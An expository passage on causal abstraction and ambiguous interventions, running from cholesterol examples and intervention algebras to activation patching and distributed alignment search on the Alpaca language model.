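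The second version needs two probabilities to be exactly equal, and common methods for learning causal graphs from data assume that such coincidences do not occur. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, every statistical independence results from the structure of the graph rather than from particular probability values. Applied strictly, it would rule out a determinate effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines relax it for such cases. They also show that allowing for ambiguity makes the results less informative. In both versions, a method that allows for it can only return "can't tell" about whether changing total cholesterol affects the other disease, while a method that assumes unambiguous manipulations concludes that there is no effect.

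### Grouping states by their effects

One way to avoid ambiguity is to split the variable until every way of producing a value has the same effect. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, give a general procedure for doing so. Let i be a complete low-level state of the cause, such as every pixel of an image, and j a complete low-level state of the effect, such as the activity of every recorded neuron. Writing man(i) for physically setting the cause to i, two states belong to the same causal class if

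P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every j

The effect's states also fall into classes, with two states in the same class if they are equally likely after every manipulation of the cause. Chalupka and colleagues call the cause and effect classes together the fundamental causal partition, the coarsest description that keeps all the causal information. An experimenter can intervene on the high-level cause by choosing any low-level state in the desired class, because all of them have the same effect.

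In a simulated test of the algorithm, images affect 100 neurons. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons produce a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half are unaffected by the image but synchronise in a rhythm of their own half of the time. From 10,000 images and the responses to them, the algorithm recovered four classes of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and four classes of response (pulse, rhythm, both, neither). Grouping the responses by appearance would have split each true class in two, according to whether the irrelevant neurons synchronised. The algorithm avoids this because it groups images by what they cause and responses by how likely each image is to cause them.

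Such experiments take a lot of resources, but passive observation alone generally cannot reveal the causal classes, because a hidden factor may influence both the image and the response. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in general, each causal class is a union of classes found by observation. An experimenter can therefore group the states by observation first and then use experiments to decide which groups to merge.

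The cholesterol examples show how much splitting the method may require. In the first version of the heart disease example, all four probabilities differ, so there are four classes and no simplification. In the second version, there are three classes, matching low, medium and high, if heart disease is the only effect of interest, but four if the other disease is included. With the invented formula, 150 LDL and 50 HDL is in the same class as 125 LDL and no HDL because both give a score of 250. The classes are then the values of R. This variable is unambiguous, but it is no longer a measure of cholesterol in any ordinary sense, and saying that it causes the risk score tells us nothing new.

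### Requiring the summary to preserve effects

Chalupka and colleagues build the grouping from the effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, start with a proposed grouping and state what it has to satisfy. Their abstract invariance condition says that for any two low-level states v₁ and v₂ with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), every context u and every group i,

τᵢ(fᵢ(v₁, u)) = τᵢ(fᵢ(v₂, u))

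Here fᵢ(v, u) stands for the values that the equations of group i produce when their inputs come from v. If two states are the same at the high level, each group's equations must produce values from them that are also the same at the high level. The step from votes to winner satisfies this condition, since two sets of votes with the same group totals produce the same winner.

The paper's own cholesterol model violates the requirement that every way of setting a high-level variable to a given value has the same effect. LDL and HDL are each 0 or 1, and heart disease occurs when LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, except that chance reverses the outcome 10 per cent of the time. Setting LDL to 1 and HDL to 0 therefore gives heart disease with probability 0.9, while setting LDL to 0 and HDL to 1 gives it with probability 0.1. The sum of LDL and HDL is 1 in both cases, so no high-level model that uses the sum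 can match both probabilities.

Xia and Bareinboim show that the difference, LDL − HDL, works better. It separates the two conflicting states and groups the state where both kinds are 0 with the state where both are 1, which has the same effect. They add that the difference works here because the model is so simple. Heart disease has probability 0.1 in every state except the one with high LDL and low HDL, so an even coarser variable that records only whether the person is in that state also satisfies the invariance condition. Any grouping that preserves the effects satisfies this condition, and causal classes are the coarsest such grouping.

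Xia and Bareinboim prove that a grouping supports a high-level model that answers every observational, interventional and counterfactual question correctly if and only if the low-level model, or another one that gives the same answers to all such questions, satisfies the condition. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome may already be known. When the condition fails, better data or better high-level equations won't help, because one high-level question has two different answers in the low-level model.

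### Treating the lost detail as noise

Many useful variables fail this demanding standard. Doctors measured total cholesterol before they could separate its components, and economists use gross domestic product although very different mixtures of spending can produce the same total. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) introduces projected abstractions for such variables. A projected abstraction keeps the lossy variable and treats the omitted detail as unobserved randomness in the high-level model. Setting the variable then gives a distribution of outcomes, even if the low-level model would give a definite outcome once the detail was known.

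The population that Spirtes and Scheines describe can illustrate the idea. A medium total occurs in 12 per cent of people through high HDL and in 32 per cent through high LDL. If we fill in the missing detail in these proportions, setting the total to medium gives heart disease with probability

(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

This is the averaged answer from their list, and it is well defined. But suppose the two rates are exchanged, so that 40 per cent of people have high HDL and 20 per cent have high LDL. The same calculation then gives 0.29. Cholesterol still affects the heart in the same way, but medium total cholesterol now puts the risk well below 0.48 instead of above it. An equation that treats lost detail as noise therefore depends on both the mechanism and the population, and it may fail in a different population or when a drug changes the usual mix of HDL and LDL.

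### Naming the intervention

Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, argue that using only unambiguous variables is infeasible in practice. They propose that anyone who speaks of intervening on an aggregate should also say how. In their definition, an intervention that sets an aggregate to a value comes with a probability distribution, called the micro-realisation, over low-level states that all have that aggregate value. They compare this to a company in which managers set a target for total sales and the staff decide which products to sell more of.

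An intervention on a high-level variable has a well-defined effect once we specify how the low-level variables change. In the first version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, setting total cholesterol to medium by raising HDL alone gives a 0.1 probability of heart disease, while raising LDL alone gives 0.8. Zhu and colleagues give particular attention to natural interventions, which reproduce the mixture of low-level states already found among people with the same total. For a medium total, this again gives a probability of 0.61.

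The choice of micro-realisation can determine whether two aggregates appear to be confounded. Confounding normally means that a common cause makes an observed association differ from the effect of an intervention. Xia and Bareinboim give a standard example, in which wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses of a drug and are the only ones it helps. About 85 per cent of the patients who take both doses recover, but only 50 per cent would recover if everyone had to take both.

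The cholesterol population has no such common cause. Among people with a medium total, 61 per cent have heart disease. If a researcher sets the total to medium by raising HDL, the rate is 10 per cent, and an analyst who sees only the totals will suspect a hidden common cause. If the researcher uses a natural intervention instead, the rate is 61 per cent and the apparent confounding disappears. Zhu and colleagues show that a suitable micro-realisation can also make a confounded relation look unconfounded.

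Naming the intervention is the most accurate of these responses, but it gives up part of the benefit of a high-level variable, because each intervention must again specify the detail that the variable was meant to summarize. Natural interventions partly avoid this problem, since an analyst can take the mixture from observation, but real drugs and policies have no particular tendency to reproduce that mixture.

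### Averages with no fixed causal direction

In the cholesterol example it is at least clear that cholesterol affects the heart and not the other way round. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe a small model in which aggregation leaves even the direction open. It has four variables and two equations:

Y₁ = X₁

X₂ = Y₂

So X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂. The high-level variables are the two averages, X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. Suppose all four variables start at 0 and someone wants to raise one of the averages to 1:

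| Intervention | X̄ afterwards | Ȳ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ ← 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ ← 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y₁ ← 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y₂ ← 2 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ finds that raising X̄ raises Ȳ but raising Ȳ does not change X̄, and concludes that X̄ causes Ȳ. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ concludes, on equally good evidence, that Ȳ causes X̄. Setting X₁ to 2 + c and X₂ to −c raises X̄ by 1 and Ȳ by 1 + c/2, so the effect on Ȳ can take any value, depending on c. The arrows between the two groups form a loop, which is why cluster graphs and constructive abstractions exclude this grouping.

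Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that causal direction among such variables depends on which actions are available and is "not a property of the system alone". They therefore propose defining causation in terms of a given set of elementary actions. Under this definition, X causes Y if each action either changes X while preserving the relation between X and Y, or changes the relation while leaving X unchanged.

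Janzing and Garrido Mejia illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls. One can swap a red ball for a blue one, swap a blue ball for a red one, add a red ball, or remove a red ball. Swapping changes the number of blue balls but keeps the total fixed, so the same rule still relates the number of red balls to the number of blue balls. Adding or removing red balls changes that rule but not the number of blue balls. The number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls under the definition. This sounds odd, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit it may. If the urn stands for a chemical reaction that turns red molecules into blue ones, the product is the cause and the raw material is the effect.

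Other definitions leave the modeller to decide which interventions to allow, and the proposal makes that choice explicit. It does not specify which actions should count as elementary, so two people who disagree about that can both apply the definition correctly and still draw arrows in opposite directions for the same system.

### Aggregated treatments in economics and medicine

Ambiguity also affects published estimates. Researchers who cannot run an experiment often use an instrumental variable, which shifts the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. One well-known study used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) point out that education, like calorie intake or gross domestic product, is an aggregate whose parts may have different effects, and they work out what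 the usual estimate measures when they do.

Their model is linear. The treatment is a weighted sum of unobserved components, A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, and raising component j by one unit changes the outcome by βⱼ. The instrument changes component j by δⱼ. In this setting the standard methods all estimate the quantity

(β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ) / (α₁δ₁ + … + αₖδₖ)

An actual policy, however, raises A in its own way. If it raises component j by dⱼ on average for each unit increase in A, its effect is β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ. Like Zhu and colleagues, Tsao and colleagues describe the policy by a probability distribution over the components for each value of A. Tsao and colleagues maintain that every causal claim about an aggregate treatment presupposes such a distribution. To keep the usual meaning of a linear effect, they require the policy to cut the components off from their ordinary causes, to give the stated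 total, and to have the same effect per unit at every level of A.

With the invented risk score, the αs are both 1, and the βs are 2 for LDL and −1 for HDL. A genetic instrument that raised LDL and HDL equally would give an estimate of 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol, and one that raised LDL three times as much as HDL would give 1.25. The true effect per unit is 2 for a drug that raises the total through LDL alone and −1 for one that raises it through HDL alone. Each instrument's estimate is correct for an intervention that changes LDL and HDL in the same proportion as the instrument does, but there is usually no reason to expect a policy to do so.

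The estimate is guaranteed to match the policy's effect in two main cases. In the first, which Tsao and colleagues call proportional aggregation, each βⱼ is the same multiple of αⱼ, so only the total matters. For education, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as the same extra time in high school. In the second, an instrument-tuned intervention, the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument does. Tsao and colleagues call this highly contrived, because the policymaker would have to know in detail how the instrument affects each component, or be extraordinarily lucky. Other combinations of coefficients can also make the errors cancel.

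Their simulations show how far the estimate can be from the true effect. When two components have effects of 1 and 2 and the instrument moves both equally, the estimate converges to 1.5 as the sample grows. The true effect is 2 − d₁, where d₁ is the policy's effect on the first component. It falls from 4 to 0 as d₁ rises from −2 to 2, and equals 1.5 only when d₁ is 0.5.

Researchers who see only the aggregate cannot easily detect the problem. When the random terms are normally distributed, the model with hidden components produces exactly the same data as a model in which the treatment is a single quantity and the instrument also affects the outcome directly. Researchers who use an instrumental variable have to assume there is no such direct effect. Tsao and colleagues argue that the standard corrections for a direct effect do not work for the model with hidden components, because the right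 correction depends on which policy the researcher is considering.

### Composition and reversibility

Ambiguity can also show up in the high-level model, as a violation of two rules that every structural causal model without loops obeys. In these rules, Yₓ is the value Y takes in a given context when someone sets X to x.

Composition says that holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway makes no difference:

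if Wₓ = w, then Yₓ,w = Yₓ

X may be empty, and then the rule covers a single intervention that sets W to its actual value. Reversibility rules out a certain kind of mutual support between two variables:

if Yₓ,w = y and Wₓ,y = w, then Yₓ = y

If setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y equals y without either intervention.

A model containing only total cholesterol (T) and a risk score (R) can violate composition, the principle that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. A person with 150 LDL and 50 HDL has a total of 200 and a risk score of 250. If the only way to set the total is a treatment that makes LDL and HDL equal, then setting this person's total to 200 gives them 100 of each and lowers their risk score to 100, even though their total was already 200.

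The two averages can violate reversibility. Suppose people always change X̄ through X₁ and Ȳ through Y₂, and all four variables start at 0. The table above shows that setting X̄ to 1 makes Ȳ equal 1, and setting Ȳ to 1 makes X̄ equal 1. Reversibility then requires Ȳ to have been 1 from the start, but it was 0. This happens even though the low-level model is ordinary, because the two interventions work through different components and the averages don't show which component was changed.

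Many statisticians prefer the potential-outcomes framework to structural models. A potential-outcomes model lists what would happen to each individual under each intervention. It contains no equations, so it need not obey composition or reversibility. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), Ibeling and Icard prove that every such model, including those that break these rules, is an abstraction of a more detailed model that structural equations can represent. Any failure of the rules, as in the examples above, can therefore be explained by detail that the variables leave out.

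The theorem guarantees only that a suitable detailed model exists. It does not identify the missing detail or show that the world contains it. A variable can also obey both rules and still be ambiguous. For example, if every available treatment preserves each person's ratio of LDL to HDL, setting the total to its current value changes nothing, so composition holds. But a new drug that alters the ratio would produce a different score at the same total.

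## When interventions combine like settings of a single variable

Most of the interventions described so far fix a variable at a constant value, which is too limited when the same low-level variables carry several high-level quantities at once. In neural networks, a concept often involves many neurons, and a neuron often contributes to many concepts. In *Causal Abstraction* (final version 2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow much more general operations on a model and identify those that still behave like settings of a variable.

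### Operations that transform equations

The rotated bits described earlier show why constants are not enough. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two coordinates, they store the bits as follows:

| First bit | Second bit | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

To set the first bit to 1 and leave the second unchanged, an intervention should change (Y₁, Y₂) to (0.94, −0.34) if the second bit is 0 and to (1.28, 0.60) if it is 1. Fixing both variables at constants would also fix the second bit, and fixing only one of them can produce a point that does not encode any pair of bits.

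A soft intervention can replace the equations for Y₁ and Y₂ with new ones that give the right pair in both cases. But setting the second bit in the same way then replaces both equations again, and the first bit goes back to its old value.

Geiger and colleagues solve this with what they call an interventional, which transforms whatever equations the model currently has. Calling the function in a variable's equation its mechanism, they define an interventional on a set of variables X as a function

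current mechanisms of X ↦ new mechanisms of X

An ordinary intervention is the special case of an interventional that ignores the current mechanisms and returns constants. A soft intervention also ignores them, but returns specific new functions. To set the first bit, an interventional takes the output of the current mechanisms, rotates it back, replaces the first bit with 1 and rotates the result forward. The second bit keeps the value the current mechanisms give it, even if an earlier interventional set that value.

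The same method works for any one-to-one change of variables τ. If F(v) is the state that the current mechanisms compute from the state v, the new mechanisms compute

τ⁻¹(τ(F(v)) with the chosen variables overwritten)

Geiger and colleagues prove that the model in the new variables is then an exact transformation of the original.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give an even smaller example. It replaces two bits, X₁ and X₂, with Y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and Y₂, which equals X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 makes Y₁ equal to Y₂, so in the new variables the intervention copies Y₂ into Y₁ instead of fixing a variable at a constant.

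### Two laws

An interventional can be any function from mechanisms to mechanisms, and most such functions do not isolate a meaningful part of a system. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of interventionals that combine in the way ordinary settings of variables do. If x ∘ y means doing x and then y, settings of variables obey two laws:

- if x and y set different variables, x ∘ y = y ∘ x;
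- if x and y set the same variable, x ∘ y = y.

Setting two different variables gives the same result in either order, and setting the same variable again overrides the earlier setting. Geiger and colleagues call a set of operations with this structure an intervention algebra.

One of their examples consists of operations that change a single digit of a number. Writing p for the digit's place, counted from 0 at the right, and q for the new digit, the operation replaces a mechanism F with

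F − (current digit in place p) · 10ᵖ + q · 10ᵖ

Suppose someone keys 123 into the doubling calculator, so the display would show 246. Setting the tens digit to 7 gives 246 − 40 + 70 = 276, and setting the units digit to 3 then gives 273. The opposite order gives 243 and then 273, so the two operations commute. If someone sets the tens digit to 7 and then to 2, the display shows 226, as if the first operation had never happened. Each digit therefore behaves like a variable with ten values, although the original model has only one variable for the whole number.

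Flipping a bit breaks the second law. The flip replaces a mechanism F with 1 − F, so doing it twice restores the original mechanism, whereas setting a variable twice to the same value has the same effect as setting it once. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, Y records whether a digit X is greater than 5. Applied once, a soft intervention that makes Y record whether X is at most 5 gives the same model as an interventional that negates Y's current equation. Repeating the soft intervention changes nothing more, but repeating the negation restores the original equation.

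Geiger and colleagues also prove that the two laws fully describe how settings combine. One can reduce any sequence of settings by deleting each step that a later step cancels and sorting the rest into a standard order. For example, "tens to 7, units to 3, tens to 2" reduces to "tens to 2, units to 3". Two sequences are equivalent exactly when they reduce to the same result. A modeller can therefore start with operations and construct variables from them, treating operations that cancel one another as values of one variable and assigning operations that commute to different variables. This also works for soft interventions on single variables and their combinations, in which case the values of the new variables are whole equations.

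The laws also determine when one operation extends another, which the order condition on ω depends on. An operation λ′ extends λ if doing λ after λ′ changes nothing, that is, if λ′ ∘ λ = λ′. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) keeps the older approach, which requires only an ordering of the interventions, not laws about how they combine.

The joint interventions on the two devices obey the second law. Setting A and P both to 1 and then both to 0 has the same effect as only setting both to 0. These interventions also commute with settings of B, so they behave like settings of one variable with two values.

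The single-instance intervention A ← 0 doesn't fit alongside the joint settings. If it comes after a joint setting of both outputs to 1, the agent takes both boxes, finds the opaque box full and gets 1,001,000 dollars. If it comes before, the joint setting overrides it and the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars. Because the order matters, the two operations do not set different variables, but they do not set the same variable either, because a later A ← 0 leaves P at 1. A model in which F summarises A and P therefore cannot also treat A as a separate variable. Yudkowsky's diagrams avoid this conflict by making F a separate cause of A and P, so that setting F leaves their equations in place.

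Obeying the laws is weak evidence that a variable corresponds to a real part of a system, because every one-to-one change of variables produces operations that obey them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example with four input bits. In one circuit, B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output C records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. In a second circuit, D₁ also records whether the first two inputs match, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂.

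No component of the second circuit records whether the last two inputs match, but D₁ and D₂ together determine this, so a one-to-one translation connects the two circuits. Setting B₁ to 1 in the first circuit corresponds to a more complicated operation in the second, which fixes D₁ at 1 and makes D₂ test whether the last two inputs match. These operations obey both laws, but it is still debatable whether the second circuit carries out the first circuit's algorithm.

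### Alignments

Geiger and colleagues use an alignment to connect each high-level variable with its own group of low-level variables. An alignment consists of

- a partition of the kind described earlier, with a group Π_X for each high-level variable X and a group Π_⊥ for the variables left out;
- for each X, a map π_X from settings of the group Π_X to values of X, which must reach every value of X.

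τ applies these maps to a complete low-level state, and ω applies them to the groups that an intervention sets. H is a constructive abstraction of L under the alignment if it is an exact transformation of L with this τ and ω.

Under this definition, ω translates an intervention only if the intervention sets all or none of the variables in each group. An earlier version of *Causal Abstraction* instead used Beckers and Halpern's calculation, which can give a different result. Suppose a group contains two bits, both normally 1, and the high-level variable records whether they differ. Setting the first bit to 0 leaves both high-level values possible, so Beckers and Halpern's calculation translates it into the empty intervention. The high-level model then wrongly predicts that the bits are equal, as they would be without the intervention. Under the 2025 definition, the intervention has no translation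 because it sets only one of the two bits, so the high-level model does not have to predict its effect. If A and P formed a group, setting A alone would likewise have no translation.

Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstractions also preserve how interventions combine. Combining two low-level interventions and translating the result gives the same high-level intervention as translating each one and then combining them.

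An alignment depends on the chosen description of the low-level system. Zaghw and colleagues prove that a one-to-one change of description preserves every constructive abstraction built on a given set of variable groups exactly when it re-describes each group separately and then, optionally, rearranges the variables, moving the groups with them. The change in their two-bit example fails this test because recovering X₁ afterward requires both Y₁ and Y₂.

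A change that mixes groups can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose four bits are split into two groups of two, and each high-level variable records whether the bits in its group differ. Flipping both bits of the first group whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the groups, but it does not change whether the first two bits differ, so the high-level variables are unaffected.

When several low-level settings correspond to one high-level value, an alignment does not specify which to use. Zaghw and colleagues faced this choice in an experiment with autoencoders, networks that learn to encode and reconstruct data. To set a high-level variable, they chose the nearest suitable setting of the corresponding low-level group in one network and transferred the change to other networks. The error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction alone. However, they used only the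 four of ten recipient networks that reconstructed the data accurately, and the networks' structure matched the way the researchers had generated the data.

### Total and partial maps

Geiger and colleagues mention in a footnote that Beckers and Halpern require each π to be total, giving every setting of a group a high-level value, while they themselves allow partial maps "for more flexibility". A switch with three positions shows the difference. It controls two lamps:

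| Switch | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| down | off | off |
| halfway | on | off |
| up | on | on |

The high-level model has a switch with only two values, "off" and "on", and both lamps follow it. The model is correct when the low-level switch is down or up, but a total map must also give the halfway position a value. If halfway counts as "on", the model wrongly predicts that lamp 2 is on, and if it counts as "off", the model wrongly predicts that lamp 1 is off. Changing the high-level equations would not help, because one high-level value would still cover two positions that affect the lamps differently.

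A partial map can leave the halfway position without a value. Setting the switch halfway then has no translation, and the two-valued model is a constructive abstraction for all the interventions that do have one. The lamps still behave differently when the switch is halfway, but the model no longer has to predict this.

A modeller who uses a partial map still cannot ignore states that the system reaches under an intervention the model covers. Geiger and colleagues give every state without a high-level value a special marker, which never matches a high-level state. Suppose that a handle with three positions moves the switch, and the high-level model includes all three. Moving the handle to the middle then has a translation, but it puts the switch halfway, where it has no high-level value, so the two models disagree. To exclude the switch's halfway position, the modeller must also exclude the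 handle's middle position.

The freedom to leave states out of τ partly undoes Beckers and Halpern's requirement that a strong abstraction cover every intervention that has a translation, because removing a state also removes the interventions that would set it. With the invented cholesterol formula, either R = T/2 or R = 1.25·T becomes exact if the map gives a total only to the mixture of LDL and HDL that fits the equation. Each equation then describes a constructive abstraction, as long as people's cholesterol has the chosen mixture when nobody intervenes. Anyone who claims to have found a constructive abstraction with a partial map should therefore say which states the map excludes and why those states do not matter.

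For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues propose leaving out settings of a group that no input to the network produces. This rule is easier to defend than a choice made to suit one equation, but the resulting abstraction does not describe how the network behaves in states outside its normal operation.

### From a network to an algorithm in three steps

Each of the three operations introduced earlier handles one part of an alignment. Marginalisation removes the variables in Π_⊥, a variable merge combines each remaining group into a single variable, and a value merge applies the maps π.

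Merging values can improve an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson colour caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target, so it is better to merge the shades into "red". But merging can remove distinctions that the high-level model needs. In an example from the earlier version of *Causal Abstraction*, X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2. If a modeller merges the two values of X, the high-level model no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3.

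Geiger and colleagues illustrate all three operations with a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

Y₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)

Y₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)

Y₃ = ReLU(X₁ + X₂)

Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

For the inputs 5 and 3, the three intermediate values are 2, 0 and 8, so Z = 5. In general, Y₁ + Y₂ is the difference between the inputs and Y₃ is their sum, and half the total of these is always the larger input. The three operations simplify the network as follows:

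| Step | Intermediate variables | Equation for Z |
|---|---|---|
| original network | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) |
| marginalise Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂) |
| merge Y₁ and Y₂ | Y* = (Y₁, Y₂) | the same, using both parts of Y* |
| merge the values of Y* | Y* = 1 or 0 | X₁ if Y* = 1, X₂ if Y* = 0 |

The final model is a simple algorithm that checks which input is larger and returns it. The first two steps work as described, but in the last, Geiger and colleagues mistakenly set Y* to 1 when Y₁ ≥ 0 and to 0 otherwise. ReLU's output is never negative, so this condition always holds and the algorithm always returns X₁. For the inputs 3 and 5, it would return 3. The condition should be Y₁ > 0, which holds exactly when X₁ is larger than X₂. If the inputs are equal, the corrected algorithm sets Y* to 0 and returns X₂, which is also correct.

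Even with this correction, the final model is not a constructive abstraction, because it gives wrong answers when someone sets Y* directly. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and we set (Y₁, Y₂) to (2, 0). The network gives Z = ½(2 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 2.5. In the algorithm, this intervention sets Y* to 1, so Z equals X₁, which is 1. Setting the pair to (3, 0) also sets Y* to 1, but the network then gives 3, so no equation for Z in terms of Y* and the inputs could be right in both cases. Setting Y* is an ambiguous manipulation because the network uses the size of the difference between the inputs, while the algorithm keeps only its sign.

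The problem remains even if we leave out settings that no input produces, because the network produces (2, 0) from the inputs 5 and 3, and (3, 0) from the inputs 5 and 2. The algorithm matches the network exactly under interventions on the inputs and the output, so anyone who tested only those would wrongly conclude that the network contains a two-valued variable that selects the larger input.

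## Swapping internal states to find an algorithm's variables in a neural network

The intermediate state (2, 0), which exposed the flaw in the larger-number algorithm, also occurs when the network runs normally on other inputs. An experimenter could therefore have run the network on those inputs first and copied the state into another run. This operation is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. Researchers use it to test whether groups of neurons act as an algorithm's variables.

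### One swap, step by step

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The obvious algorithm has the same structure as the four-bit circuit described earlier:

Y₁ = whether the first two shapes match

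Y₂ = whether the last two shapes match

Z = whether Y₁ and Y₂ agree

The network has two input neurons for each shape and eight neurons in its first hidden layer. Its designers chose the weights by hand so that the first four of these neurons compare the first pair and the other four compare the second pair. The hypothesis is that these two groups correspond to Y₁ and Y₂. One swap tests the second group as follows:

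1. Choose a base input, here pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false".
2. Choose a source input, here square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Now only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false".
3. Run the network on the source input and record the four neurons that correspond to Y₂.
4. Run the network on the base input, but hold those four neurons at the recorded values and let all later neurons respond.
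5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Y₁ keeps its base value, "true", and Y₂ takes its source value, also "true", so Z is "true".
6. Compare the two answers.

The network also answers "true". Neither input gives that answer without the swap, so the network can't just be repeating its answer to either one. An experimenter can also swap both groups at once, taking each from a different source input.

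The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Code published with *Causal Abstraction* confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

This network is an unusually easy case because its first group of neurons depends only on the first pair of shapes and its second group only on the second pair. The swap above therefore puts the hidden layer in the state that the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) would produce. In a trained network, each neuron may depend on the whole input, and a swap can create combinations of activations that no input produces.

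### How the method builds its own map

In a large network nobody can write down an alignment's maps in advance, so the experimenter specifies only which neurons go with which variable and how the inputs correspond. *Causal Abstraction* gives a rule that supplies the rest. For a group of neurons in state z,

- if some input x puts the group in state z, π(z) is the value that the algorithm's variable has on x;
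- if no input does, π(z) is undefined.

In the example, the state recorded from the source input has the value "true" because Y₂ is true on that input. Many states can share a value. The group responds to the difference between two shapes' numerical codes, so a square with a pentagon and a triangle with a pentagon produce different states, but both states count as "does not match".

The rule that labels each state of the neurons with the variable's value on the same input can fail, because two inputs may produce the same neural state but different values of the variable. Those neurons then can't be correctly aligned with that variable, since their state doesn't preserve a distinction the algorithm needs. When the rule works, it only labels the states. The swaps then test whether all states with the same label have the same effect, which an unambiguous manipulation requires.

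The resulting map is partial, and the swaps don't test how the network behaves in unlabelled states. This matters for activation steering, in which engineers add a fixed vector to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. The vector can move neurons to values that no input produces. It may even change neurons that have the same value for every input, which a swap would leave unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* concludes that successful swaps imply some ability to control a network, but that successful steering does not imply that swaps would succeed.

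### Scores, and variables spread over many neurons

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

This measure compares only the final outputs, not the intermediate variables. If the base and source are always the same input, it reduces to how often the network and the algorithm agree without intervention. The score also needs a baseline because, in a task with two possible answers, a swap that has no effect on the network still counts as a success whenever the algorithm's answer stays the same.

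Copying neurons one by one fails if the network spreads a variable over several of them, as with the rotated bits in the previous section. A distributed interchange intervention rotates the base and source states back, copies the chosen coordinates from the source and rotates the result forward. If h is the state of a layer, the new state is

h_new = R⁻¹(D·R·h_source + (1 − D)·R·h_base)

where R is the rotation and D keeps the coordinates being copied and sets the others to zero.

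The right rotation is usually unknown, so distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns it. The method performs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's outputs after the same swaps, and adjusts R to reduce the disagreement while keeping the network's weights fixed. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, whose weights showed no visible sign of the algorithm, the method found a rotation under which the network and the algorithm matched exactly.

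The search picks a rotation that makes the swaps succeed, so the rotation may work only on the examples used to find it. Experimenters therefore have to test it on new examples and compare it with controls.

### Price checks in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply such tests to a large language model. The model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two given prices and no otherwise. It answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

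Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. They used a version of the search that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and applied it at many positions in the text and in seven of the model's 32 layers. The table gives the best score for each algorithm and the approximate score of a random rotation:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best score | Random rotation |
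|---|---|---|---|
| left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| both boundaries | that, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| midpoint distance | the midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| bracket identity | the pair of prices | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The midpoint algorithm scores 0.70, which is only about 0.10 above the random-rotation baseline, while the left boundary algorithm scores about 0.40 above its baseline. The left boundary algorithm is compatible with the other successful algorithm, because dropping the upper-price variable from that algorithm gives the left boundary algorithm.

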